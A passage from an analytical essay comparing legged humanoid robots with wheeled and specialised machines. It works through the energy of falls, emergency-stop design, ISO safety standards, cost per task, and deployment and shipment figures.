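hours of data a year. With 100 robots, eight hours a day, 250 days and half the time usable, that is 100,000 hours. The fleet would collect as much as Zheng's entire video collection in about 52 working days.

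The robot's shape affects this sum only through its price, which limits *N*, and its reliability, which limits *u*. A humanoid is probably a poor choice on both counts for collecting data about arms and hands, because fixed arms cost less and cannot fall over. XDOF ran its tests on six identical two-armed stations and could complete 480 trials in a day, or 80 per station. Mobile robots are more useful for recording in real homes and workplaces, where the variety that helped so much in *EgoStudy* is easier to find, but they can use wheels instead of legs.

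If OpenAI has already decided to sell a humanoid, it has reason to collect training data with one, because examples from the same body are usually the most valuable. The same reasoning would apply equally to a wheeled robot if OpenAI sold that instead. The job listing that Mossalgue describes mentions several robot forms, which suggests that OpenAI does not intend to collect all its data with humanoids.

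## Falls, safety and what people expect of a human shape

A robot that uses people's buildings and tools will usually have people around it. Brooks thinks this is unavoidable, because an owner who could keep people out would do better to build a special-purpose machine. In home care, a robot might work centimetres from an elderly person who leans on it. A robot given a human shape for Altman's reason must therefore be safe close to people, and legs make that harder to achieve.

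### The energy of a fall

When a robot of mass *m* falls, and its centre of mass starts at height *h*, it can release up to

*E* = *mgh*

For a 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, *E* is about 620 joules. A fall releases slightly less, because the centre of mass is still about 10 centimetres above the floor when the robot is lying down. A person under the robot would absorb only part of that energy, since much of it would go into the floor and the robot itself.

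A falling person of the same weight has just as much energy, but people are soft, put their hands out and try not to land on anyone. A study group at the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, collected data on more than 160 humanoid models and found that nearly all have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. The group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), gives an average height of 163 centimetres and an average weight of 66 kilograms, and warns that a falling humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

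If a robot of average height *H* topples stiffly, like a felled tree, its head hits the floor at about √(3*gH*), or 25 kilometres per hour. The fall takes about 1.2 seconds from a 5-degree lean, but the second half of the arc takes only a quarter of a second. An adult who notices the lean early can step away, but a toddler probably won't.

Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by 8 and the height of its centre of mass by 2, so it multiplies the energy of a fall by 16. A half-size copy of the 70-kilogram robot would weigh less than 9 kilograms and fall with 39 joules, so small humanoids give a misleading impression of how safe large ones are. Real robots roughly follow this rule. X2-N, the humanoid with wheels in its feet, would weigh about 60 kilograms if scaled up to the average humanoid height of 163 centimetres, not far below the average weight of 66. A humanoid of average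 size is 25% taller than X2-N but falls with about 2.7 times the energy.

Brooks makes the same argument with smaller numbers. He says that a robot 50% bigger needs 3.4 times as much energy, and one twice as big needs 8 times as much. He starts from *F* = *ma*, but that gives the *force* needed for the same acceleration. Energy is force times distance, and a bigger robot falls farther, so the correct factors for a fall are about 5 and 16. His conclusion is still right, and if anything understated. His figure of 8 is correct for limbs moving at the same speed, whose energy is ½*mv*². Brooks does say that the true factor could be above 8, but he says this is because a limb's strength grows only with its cross-section, so a bigger robot needs proportionally thicker legs.

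Brooks worries about the legs as well as the falling weight. When a robot starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to keep it upright. If that fails, the legs can swing at high speed and hit whatever is in the way. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot.

### The emergency-stop problem

Factories can make a robot arm safe by cutting its power. Brakes then clamp the joints, and the arm stays where it is because its base is bolted to the floor. A humanoid with locked joints has only two small feet to stand on, and Prather and Keller conclude that engineers must assume it will fall.

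To topple a locked body, a push has to lift its centre of mass over the edge of its base. If that edge is a horizontal distance *d* away, the energy needed is

*E* = *mg* (√(*h*² + *d*²) − *h*)

It takes about 4 joules to tip the 70-kilogram humanoid over its toes, if its feet extend 10 centimetres in front of its centre of mass. The robot has that much kinetic energy when it moves at a third of a metre per second, so it will fall forward if its joints lock while it is walking at an ordinary pace. Tipping Momaro, the wheeled disaster robot, would take 47 joules by the same calculation.

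Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, uses a "category 1" stop. The heise online article *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the emergency button leaves the actuators powered until the robot can stop without falling over. A category 0 stop would cut the power at once. The category 1 stop works well when a person presses the button and the robot is working properly. But it relies on the battery, motors, sensors and software for another second or so, and a fault in one of those may be the reason for the stop.

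A reader of Brooks's essay suggested that a robot could cut its motors once it senses it is falling. Brooks replied that the limbs would keep their kinetic energy, "like an axe falling on you", so the robot has to avoid falling.

The IEEE group proposes grading robots by how they respond to a stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cut all power immediately |
| 1 | Brake the joints |
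| 2 | Curl up, whatever the surroundings |
| 3 | Check the surroundings, then move to a safe state |
| 4 | Always move in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby |

At level 3, a robot may also keep enough power in its joints to act after the main supply fails. Level 4 is the most reassuring because it doesn't require the robot to do anything after a failure, but it would be hard to achieve in a crowded kitchen, where there may be no safe direction to fall.

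### What the safety rules require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standards for industrial robots. Under its rules for robots that work alongside people, a robot can either stop before anyone gets too close or limit its force so that contact stays below roughly the point where it starts to hurt. Both approaches assume that the robot will not fall over.

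A simple version of the distance calculation is

*S* = *v*ₚ(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*ᵣ*t*₁ + *b*

where *v*ₚ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*₁ is the robot's reaction time, *t*₂ is the time it needs to brake, and *b* is how far it travels while braking. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1, reacts in 0.2 seconds and then stops in half a second, over 25 centimetres. *S* is then about 1.6 metres. Prather and Keller suggest, purely as an illustration, that a balancing robot might also need a clear zone as wide as it is tall in every direction. Adding 1.63 metres brings *S* to 3.2 metres, close to Brooks's advice.

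A circle of that radius covers 32 square metres, compared with 8 for a robot that can't fall. A humanoid following this rule would have to stop whenever somebody came into the kitchen, which would defeat much of the purpose of building a robot to fit into human spaces.

Limiting a humanoid's force is no easier. According to Prather and Keller, nobody knows what the limits should be, and the existing ones cover planned cooperation with a robot arm, not accidental contact with passers-by. Lifting an elderly person out of bed is also beyond the current rules for collaborative robots.

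The rules also typically require industrial robots' most important safety functions to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A humanoid that worked 2,000 hours a year and fell once a year would fall 500 times as often as that limit. The comparison is rough, since many falls would hurt nobody. Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall on a bad floor without any part failing. They recommend borrowing the approach of driverless-car engineers, who also look for dangers that arise when everything works as designed.

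ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively. According to the proposal to ISO, the rules for driverless trucks exclude such robots, those for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around, and those for personal-care robots don't apply to industry. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is likely around mid-2028. By June 2026, ISO had a committee draft under review.

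ISO's draft standard covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose travel a person controls entirely by remote control. It also leaves out household robots, so even when finished it won't cover the personal robot that Altman believes everyone should have. For household robots, ISO refers makers to the personal-care standard, which calls for minimising the risk of a robot overturning but relies on stability tests for wheelchairs.

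Makers can sell humanoids before the standard is ready, but until then they must find their own way to prove the robots are safe. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It adds that, according to a guide for manufacturers, none of five planned ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots had been published. A wheeled humanoid that stays upright without power avoids most of this problem, because existing standards are written for robots with a stable base.

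### How makers reduce the risk

Fences have been the usual way to protect people from robots. In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes waist-high barriers that keep people and its robots apart. This works, but it weakens the argument for a human shape, because a factory that has to fence off an area for the robot can often rearrange that area to suit a cheaper machine.

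Agility now wants to remove the barriers. On 15 September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) calls a milestone for the industry. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot watches for people and then avoids them, stops or sits down. If sitting lowered a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass from 0.9 metres to 0.5, the energy of a fall would drop from 620 joules to about 340. If the robot could also rest in that position without power, an emergency stop would be simple again. The method still depends on detecting the person in time, and a robot in a busy aisle could spend much of its shift sitting down.

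A year earlier, Brooks had predicted that no regulator would certify walking robots to share space with people until somebody invented a much safer kind. Digit 5 is a serious attempt at one, but its unveiling doesn't mean it has been certified. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months and writes that the safety standards are far from ready.

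A lighter robot also falls with less energy. A 30-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres falls with 265 joules, less than half as much as the 70-kilogram one. But a light robot is easier to knock over and less able to push doors open.

Soft coverings reduce the force of an impact by spreading it over a longer distance. If a falling robot transfers 100 joules to a person and stops within 1 centimetre, the average force is 10,000 newtons. If padding lets it stop over 5 centimetres, the average force is 2,000 newtons. Only two makers in the IEEE group's data, 1X and Clone, had avoided hard shells. Padding doesn't reduce the robot's weight, though, so a 70-kilogram robot lying on somebody still presses down with nearly 700 newtons. The IEEE report also suggests airbags, a lower centre of mass, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas.

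The Italian company Generative Bionics is working on touch sensing over a robot's whole body. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), chief executive Daniele Pucci distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. This distinction is a problem for Altman's view that the brain matters most, because a better brain makes falls rarer, but a safety case depends on the rare occasions when the brain is wrong or the battery fails.

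Homes make those occasions more likely. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which prepares training data for AI, told Koetsier that children, pets, clutter and changing light are much harder to handle than a factory. He estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in building systems that learn from every failure. His company sells such services, but the comparison is reasonable.

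### The hazards of wheels

Wheeled robots can hurt people too. A 100-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has about 110 joules of kinetic energy, less than a fifth of the energy in the humanoid's fall but still enough to knock someone over. It could also run over a foot or pin a person against a wall.

It can also tip over if it brakes too hard. With its centre of mass at height *h* and a distance *d* behind the front edge of its base, it tips when it slows down faster than

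*a* = *gd*/*h*

If *d* is 25 centimetres and *h* is 90, the limit is 2.7 metres per second squared, so a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs at least 40 centimetres to stop. A narrow wheeled humanoid therefore has to drive slowly near people or carry its weight low to the ground. The American standard for industrial mobile robots already includes tests for whether a heavy load held far out will tip the robot over.

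These limits are easier to enforce than those on a walking robot, because engineers can calculate them in advance and have the software cap speed and reach. Brooks says safety approval is hard to get even for wheeled robots, but they are "inherently safer" than a machine that falls when it loses power. The arms are equally dangerous on either base, since both can pinch a hand or drop a hot pan.

### What people expect of a humanlike robot

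Researchers have paid more attention to physical safety than to how people respond to humanoids. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies. Most were about physical safety, and fewer were about standards or social and ethical questions.

The IEEE group received 50 written responses to a 12-question survey on the subject, from experts in human-robot interaction, experts in related fields and laypeople. One member of the group also interviewed 12 people in the United States, none of them engineers. The answers are useful for identifying concerns. But the group did not measure how people behaved around different robots, so we can't judge from its findings how large any effect is.

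All but one of the survey respondents thought that a robot's appearance affects how people communicate with it. They most often observed that a human shape makes people overestimate the robot. People assume that it moves better, notices more, reasons better and works more reliably than it does, and that it is safer to stand beside than it is. They may then ignore safety procedures. People expect less of a robot with flat surfaces and jerky movements, and the group considers this a smaller danger.

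Someone who stumbles might grab a humanoid's arm as they would grab another person's. If they push sideways with 100 newtons at a height of 1 metre, the centre of pressure under a 70-kilogram robot moves by about 15 centimetres, which is further than its feet are likely to extend. The robot then has to step or brace itself just when the person needs it to stay still. The same push would barely move a wide, heavy wheeled base, though that kind of base looks less like something to hold on to.

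A human shape can also make a robot easier to understand, because people already know how to read a turned head or an outstretched arm. Respondents suggested that robots use gaze, gestures and posture, along with lights and sounds, to signal what they are about to do. But body language only helps if the robot moves as its shape suggests, and a robot loses some of this predictability when it takes advantage of joints that outperform human ones. The electric Atlas can swivel at the waist, so a worker standing behind it could be in the path of a box without any of the usual warning signs. *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* describes an effort to standardise such signals, including gaze, pointing, touch and personal distance, on which HRI4Humanoids is still asking experts for input.

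Some respondents thought a humanlike appearance puts people at ease, while others thought it unsettles them and that designers should avoid it. They agreed more about movement. Smooth, predictable motion and familiar features such as eyes tended to produce positive reactions, while fast or jerky motion and a large, hard body produced fear.

Most interviewees thought a robot's job should determine how it looks. For basic housework, they wanted to match the robot to their home and be able to "put it away". For care work, they wanted more humanlike features, with arms and hands that move gently, and some wanted a companion that moves as precisely as a person. Expressive faces appealed mainly to young children and older adults. Twelve interviews are too few to show what most households would buy, but they give little support to the idea that people want one human shape for every job. Most of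 the features they asked for are above the waist, so a wheeled humanoid could have them too.

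## One general robot or several specialised machines

The last step in the case for humanoids is to compare costs. An owner who wants several jobs done can buy one person-shaped robot, buy a specialised machine for each job and alter the building to suit, buy a wheeled robot with the same arms, or keep paying people. Altman has given no prices, but other companies' prices and results indicate roughly when each option is cheapest.

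### Cost per completed task

For one robot, the cost of each completed task is

*c* = (*P*/*L* + *U* + *A*) / *N*

*P* is the purchase price, *L* is the robot's life in years, *U* is the yearly cost of upkeep, *A* is the yearly cost of human help, and *N* is the number of tasks completed in a year. If people finish whatever the robot fails to do, *A* = *Nfa*, where *f* is the share of tasks that fail and *a* is the cost of having a person finish one. For specialised machines, the owner adds up the same costs for every machine, plus the cost of retrofits.

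Take a small site with up to five jobs, each of which involves moving 400 items a day, or 100,000 in a year of 250 working days. A person takes 15 seconds per item and a humanoid takes 30. Allowing for charging, the humanoid works 14 hours a day, which is enough for four jobs. A rescue takes three minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, so *a* is $1.50. These figures and the ones below are illustrative:

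| | Legged humanoid | Wheeled humanoid | Specialised machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Years of use | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Upkeep per year | $15,000 | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| Retrofits, lasting 8 years | None | $10,000 for the site | $20,000 per machine |
| Tasks that need help | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Jobs one robot can cover | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The cost per task, in cents, then depends on how many jobs there are:

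| Jobs | Legged humanoid | Wheeled humanoid | Specialised machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | 26.8 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 11.4 | 14.2 |

The legged humanoid costs more than specialised machines until it has four jobs. It costs more again at five, because the owner has to buy a second robot that is idle most of the time. A worker could do the four jobs in under seven hours a day. At $60,000 a year for full shifts, the worker would cost 15 cents a task, only 3.5 cents more than the humanoid.

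The humanoid is cheaper when there are four jobs because each specialised machine is used so little. If one job involved 4,000 items a day instead of 400, a specialised machine that took 5 seconds per item would be busy for five and a half hours and cost 1.6 cents a task. The same job would need three humanoids and cost 13.5 cents a task.

The wheeled humanoid is cheaper than the legged one in every row. The legged robot would be the cheaper choice only at a site that needed more than $128,000 of retrofits before a wheeled robot could work there. A ramp and a few door motors cost far less than that, but putting a lift into an old building could cost as much.

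### Speed and reliability

The Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi has given speed and reliability figures for Tieda, a legged humanoid it is training in its car factory. *出货已超4万台，工厂准备好为“人形”买单了吗？* (2026), from the financial news agency Cailianshe (财联社), reports that the robot is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 66 kilograms and has 66 degrees of freedom. At a station for self-tapping nuts, its success rate rose from 90% in March 2026 to 98% in July. It works at 70 to 80% of a person's speed on tasks that take 3 to 5 seconds, but at about 30% on jobs of over a minute, which include moving around and looking for things.

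The humanoid in the example works at half a person's speed. At 75% of a person's speed, it could cover six jobs for 8.2 cents a task. At 30%, it could cover only two, and each task would cost 21.5 cents, 50% more than with specialised machines. This dependence on speed is a problem for the economic argument, because a general robot pays for itself by moving between jobs, and Xiaomi's robot is slowest at work that requires moving around. It is fastest when it stays at one station, where a specialised machine is usually the better buy.

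Reliability matters just as much. With four jobs and everything else unchanged, the cost in cents per task is:

| Success rate | Legged humanoid | Wheeled humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| 98% | 13.0 | 9.3 |
| 96% | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| 90% | 25.0 | 21.3 |

The legged robot has to succeed in more than 97.2% of tasks to beat the specialised machines, and the wheeled one in more than 94.8%. Tieda would have failed this test in March and passed it in July. But a failure on a production line can cost much more than three minutes of labour. If each failure also cost $10 in lost output, the legged robot would need a success rate of about 99.6%.

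The example also leaves out the cost of teaching the robot each new job, which could cancel out the benefit of versatility. The Chinese company Youibot (优艾智合) says in 未来科技界's *具身智能的“形态之争”* (2026) that its wheeled humanoid can reach 90% success on a new task after as few as 50 training examples, and then improves daily. By the figures above, the robot would lose money until it improved considerably. You Wei, who heads the robot maker Efort, told 财联社 that suppliers find it impossible to deliver speed, accuracy and versatility together at a price customers will pay.

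### What humanoids cost to buy

Humanoids sold for an average of just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, according to data from the market-research firm IDC cited in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Koetsier has also written about a "slow, basic, cheap" model at $3,555 and one from Feather at $29,990. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots. That is $300,000 per robot, though the total may include software and support. The buyer is also a related party, so the order is weak evidence of what an independent customer would pay.

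In the example with four jobs, a legged humanoid has to be priced below about $142,000 to be cheaper overall than the specialised machines. Each task would cost 24 cents with a $300,000 humanoid and 7 cents with a $30,000 one. The $30,000 humanoid would be cheaper than specialised machines even with only two jobs, if a robot at that price could do the work. With one job, even a free humanoid would be more expensive, because its upkeep and rescues cost $16,500 a year, while the specialised machine's total cost is $14,150 a year.

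The average price is a poor guide to whether any particular robot is getting cheaper to make. It seems to have fallen by a fifth from about $37,000 a year earlier. But *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reports IDC's figures for the whole of 2025 as nearly 18,000 robots and about $440 million, or roughly $24,000 each, which would mean that the average has since risen. IDC may have revised its data, but the mix of small and full-size robots probably also changed.

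Wheeled humanoids can be expensive too. The standard version of Youibot's robot costs 299,000 yuan (about $45,000). The 499,000-yuan version, for semiconductor and chemical plants, has better sensors and a waist with four degrees of freedom. The company says it has provisional orders for 4,000 robots.

### Parts and mass production

If actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, as McKinsey estimates, halving their price would cut the parts bill by 20 to 30%. A pair of legs usually has 12 joints powered by actuators, several of which must be strong enough to carry the whole robot, while a wheeled base can work with two to four drive motors. 财联社 cites a Haitong Securities estimate that, for robots of the same height, the parts for a two-legged design cost ten times as much as those for a wheeled base. This presumably compares the legs with the base alone, since the arms,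 head and computers can be the same on both.

Mass production should make all of this cheaper. A company with $50 million of design and tooling costs has to recover $50,000 on each robot if it makes 1,000 of them, but only $500 if it makes 100,000. Manufacturers also learn to waste less. If a precision part costs $100 to make, each usable one costs $200 when half fail inspection, but about $111 when 90% pass.

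Some humanoids use planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push and are hard to make well. Li Fenzhenzi, an analyst at the Chinese consultancy Zhongyan Puhua, told 财联社 that Chinese factories supply less than a fifth of the high-precision screws and that too many fail inspection. She considers this a key obstacle to cheaper robots. According to Humanoid.guide, few companies make precision gears and screws, and the motors' magnets depend heavily on rare earths processed in China.

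A common rule of thumb is that cost falls by a fixed share *r* each time total production doubles. After *k* doublings,

*C* = *C*₀(1 − *r*)ᵏ

If *r* is 15% and total production grows from 50,000 robots to 1.6 million, which is five doublings, the cost of a $30,000 robot would fall to about $13,300. IDC expects shipments of over 750,000 in 2030 alone, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), so the industry could reach a total of 1.6 million by about then.

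Forecasts like this depend on companies scaling up production, which they may fail to do. Tesla wanted to make about 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025 and missed the target. According to Humanoid.guide, Elon Musk has called Optimus the company's hardest product to scale, because most of its components and suppliers are new.

Wheeled humanoids would benefit from the same savings, but cheaper parts could help legs more. Builders and electricians will not get cheaper as quickly as robots, so retrofits will make up a growing share of the cost of using wheels. If both robots in the example cost 44% as much to buy and maintain as they do now, legs would be worth buying once the retrofits cost more than $57,000, instead of $128,000.

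### Humanoids at work

The logistics company GXO uses Agility's humanoid robot Digit at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Digit lifts plastic boxes called totes off small mobile robots and puts them on conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). GXO started with a pilot in late 2023, signed a commercial agreement in June 2024, and says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there.

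Agility also reports 65,000 hours of robot operation. If Digit had spent all those hours on the 100,000 totes, it would have moved fewer than two an hour, so most of the time must have gone on testing or other sites. The business is still small. According to Nexithon Technologies, Agility has three robots at its flagship customer, and its total revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from robot sales. If those three robots earned all of that, each brought in about $116,000 a year, more than twice the most the owner in the example could pay and still do better than with specialised machines.

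Digit's job doesn't need a human shape. Its legs bend like a bird's, as O'Brien (2025) notes in *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots*, and it holds totes with simple grippers. The robots that bring the totes already drive on the floor, so it must be smooth enough for wheels. A mobile robot with powered rollers on top could pass a tote straight to the conveyor, but GXO would have to replace or alter its current robots. Digit's advantage here is that it can connect two existing machines without changing either.

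GXO evidently finds this useful enough to continue. It plans to deploy humanoids at two more sites in 2027, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the company has also agreed to take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed.

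GXO will pay for Apollo as a service, as it already does for Digit, instead of buying it. Under such contracts, the maker usually bears more of the loss if the robot breaks down or soon becomes obsolete. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) found that twice as many users accepted this arrangement as a year earlier.

Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The targets were a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 for loading; more than 99% of parts placed correctly; and no human interventions during a shift.

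These figures suggest three parts per car. At 84 seconds a cycle, the robots could have loaded about 129 parts an hour, but they averaged 72, so they probably spent much of the time waiting or stopped. Figure also estimated that they walked 200 miles, or about 11 metres per car. A wheeled humanoid could cover that distance on a factory floor as easily. Factories have also long used fixed arms to load sheet metal, so the BMW job gives little support for the humanoid shape, though it was a useful test of the robot's endurance.

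*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports a more varied test. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Because the parts vary, this job suits a general robot better than loading the same fixture all day. But at that success rate, the robot would need help 20 times in a shift of 500 parts. The result demonstrates abilities of the model and the arms that don't depend on legs.

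Wheeled humanoids already do similar work in Chinese factories. According to 财联社, AgiBot, Galbot and AI² Robotics (智平方) have announced wheeled models at plants including those of the battery maker CATL and the display maker HKC. Galbot's S1 can carry 50 kilograms with its two arms, and it stacked and unstacked 30-kilogram boxes at a Shanghai exhibition. Buyers of a wheeled robot from Fourier, another Chinese maker, can choose grippers, suction cups or five-fingered hands, so they pay for fingers only if the job needs them.

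### Machines without a human shape

Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from lorry trailers. It has one large arm with a suction gripper, on a wheeled base about the size of a pallet. The logistics company DHL, which agreed in May 2025 to take 1,000 more of the robots, has reported rates of up to 700 boxes an hour. At that rate, one Stretch would move 100,000 boxes in 143 hours. The comparison with Digit is a little unfair, since 700 is a peak rate and Digit can only move the totes that reach it, but it shows how fast a machine designed for one job can be. Boston Dynamics also makes the humanoid Atlas, so it is evidently not relying on one shape for everything.

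Amazon has taken the opposite approach to Altman's and built warehouses around its robots. In July 2025 it said it had deployed its millionth robot, with robots in more than 300 buildings. Many are low, wheeled machines that slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who no longer has to walk the aisles. The floors, shelves and picking stations have to suit the robots, so the retrofits are large, but their cost is spread over many items. For example, a hypothetical $20 million conversion that lasted ten years in a building handling 100 million items a year would add 2 cents to the cost of each item.

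Handling items on crowded shelves is hard to automate, and Amazon doesn't use a humanlike hand for it. Its Vulcan robot stows items with two flat paddles that have built-in conveyor belts, and detects contact with force sensors. Amazon said in May 2025 that Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item it stores; people handle the rest. Amazon has also tested Digit, a humanoid robot, for moving empty totes, so it hasn't ruled out humanoids for tasks its other machines don't do.

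According to 张's *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*, warehousing is the only one of six main markets for humanoids where specialised mobile robots still dominate. This fits the cost comparison, because warehouses repeat a few jobs many times.

Conventional robot arms can use new AI models too. IDC valued China's market for AI-driven industrial robots at about 5.74 billion yuan ($860 million) in 2025, with AI on conventional industrial robots accounting for 3.62 billion yuan (63%). If a robot's AI matters more than its body, as Altman says, a factory can often install the new AI on robots it already has.

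### How many humanoids companies ship, and to whom

Estimates of humanoid shipments differ widely. For the first half of 2026, IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide and Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 for China alone. The body may define humanoids more loosely or count more small machines. By the end of September, Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

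Nearly all of these robots come from China, where AgiBot and Unitree lead the market. American companies ship far fewer. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer, while IDC put Figure's shipments in the tens and said Tesla's robot was still in internal testing.

Most buyers don't want the robots for ordinary work. IDC found that 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, performances and exhibitions, or government data-collection centres, down from 83.8% in 2025. (Koetsier calls the last group "government data centers", but IT之家 uses a Chinese term for places that collect data.) In Counterpoint's figures, factories accounted for 13% and warehouses for 5%, together about 4,000 robots worldwide in six months. Shops, guided tours and other services accounted for roughly 19%.

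Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, reached a very different estimate. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that the firm put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments. "Commercial" could include robots that perform in theme parks or greet customers in shops, which would explain much of the difference.

Unitree's accounts support the lower estimates of factory use. In the first nine months of 2025, the company earned 73.6% of its humanoid revenue from research and education and 9% from industrial applications. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working, according to Nexithon Technologies.

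The headline counts for 2026 don't separate legged humanoids from wheeled ones, but figures for 2025 give a rough split. Two-legged models earned 66.3% of the industry's revenue that year, according to Tarre. Robotics Press' *AGIBOT Ranks #1 Global Humanoid Shipments 2025* reports that about 1,412 of AgiBot's robots were wheeled, which would be a little over a quarter of its shipments. Legged robots therefore probably led the market, but much of their revenue came from performances, education and research, while demand for wheeled humanoids came from factories, warehouses and data collection.

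Humanoid makers are shifting towards wheels. 未来科技界 reports that companies launched 44 wheeled humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with 41 on two legs and 6 of other kinds, the first time wheeled models had outnumbered legged ones. These figures count launches rather than sales, but IDC also expects shipments of wheeled humanoids to grow faster, by about 120% a year until 2030, compared with just over 95% for full-size legged ones. Over five years, those rates would multiply wheeled shipments by about 52 and legged shipments by about 28.

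In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and car making will account for 72% of installations in 2027. This looks optimistic, because factories and warehouses accounted for only 18% in the first half of 2026, and industrial projects were still mostly trials in the third quarter.

### What investors and builders say

Modar Alaoui, founder of the venture fund ALM Ventures, says many researchers now believe that humanoids, or some other physical form of AI, are "going to become the norm". The belief he describes is therefore not specific to humanoids. He also organises the Humanoids Summit, so he benefits from interest in the field.

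Dai Fuquan, who chairs the Chinese investment firm Banshan Venture Capital, told 财联社 that on the flat floors of modern factories, wheeled humanoids and fixed arms beat legged robots at most stations on value, stability and running costs. He thinks legs are worth having in old factories with steps and cable trenches, in workshops on several floors, and for inspecting power and chemical plants, where altering the ground would be expensive. His firm looks for investments in joints, hands and touch sensors, which both wheeled and legged robots use, so he has less reason than most to favour either.

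Buyers worry about falls as well as price. The robot maker Topstar said one of its industrial customers looked at dozens of suppliers and shortlisted two, both of which offered wheeled robots. The customer's materials often cost tens of thousands of yuan each, and a legged robot that lost power could fall on them. Topstar sells conventional industrial robots, so it has a commercial interest in telling this story, but the customer's reasoning is sound.

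Companies that build both kinds tend to treat wheeled robots as their current product and legged ones as a long-term bet. Fourier told 未来科技界 that wheeled robots are easier to put to work and better for heavy loads, while legged ones have more potential for general-purpose use but are still difficult and expensive. Han Fengtao, the founder of Spirit AI (千寻智能), said that his company's two wheeled robots share a base and suppliers, which lowers the cost of both. Galbot, which also sells wheeled robots, sees most of the value in the AI model and says the task should determine the body. This view is close to Altman's, and it suits the commercial interests of a company that hopes to sell the same model in many bodies.

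Xiaomi makes the best case for a legged robot in a factory. It concedes that the human form doesn't matter if a company wants to automate only two or three stations, but it eventually hopes to find one method that works at many stations, so that it no longer has to design custom equipment for each. Xiaomi owns the factory and can accept years of slow progress, which a warehouse operator that pays for its robots monthly probably can't.

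Investors in China are putting more money into robots but a smaller share of it into complete humanoids. The industry raised 93.5 billion yuan ($14 billion) in the first half of 2026. Makers of whole humanoids received 12.8% of the funding, down from 31% in 2025, while 84% went to AI models, training data, and hands and touch sensors. This may simply be because investors think the leading humanoid makers are already too expensive, but most of what they now fund would work just as well in a robot on wheels.

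## Data centres, where OpenAI wants its robots first

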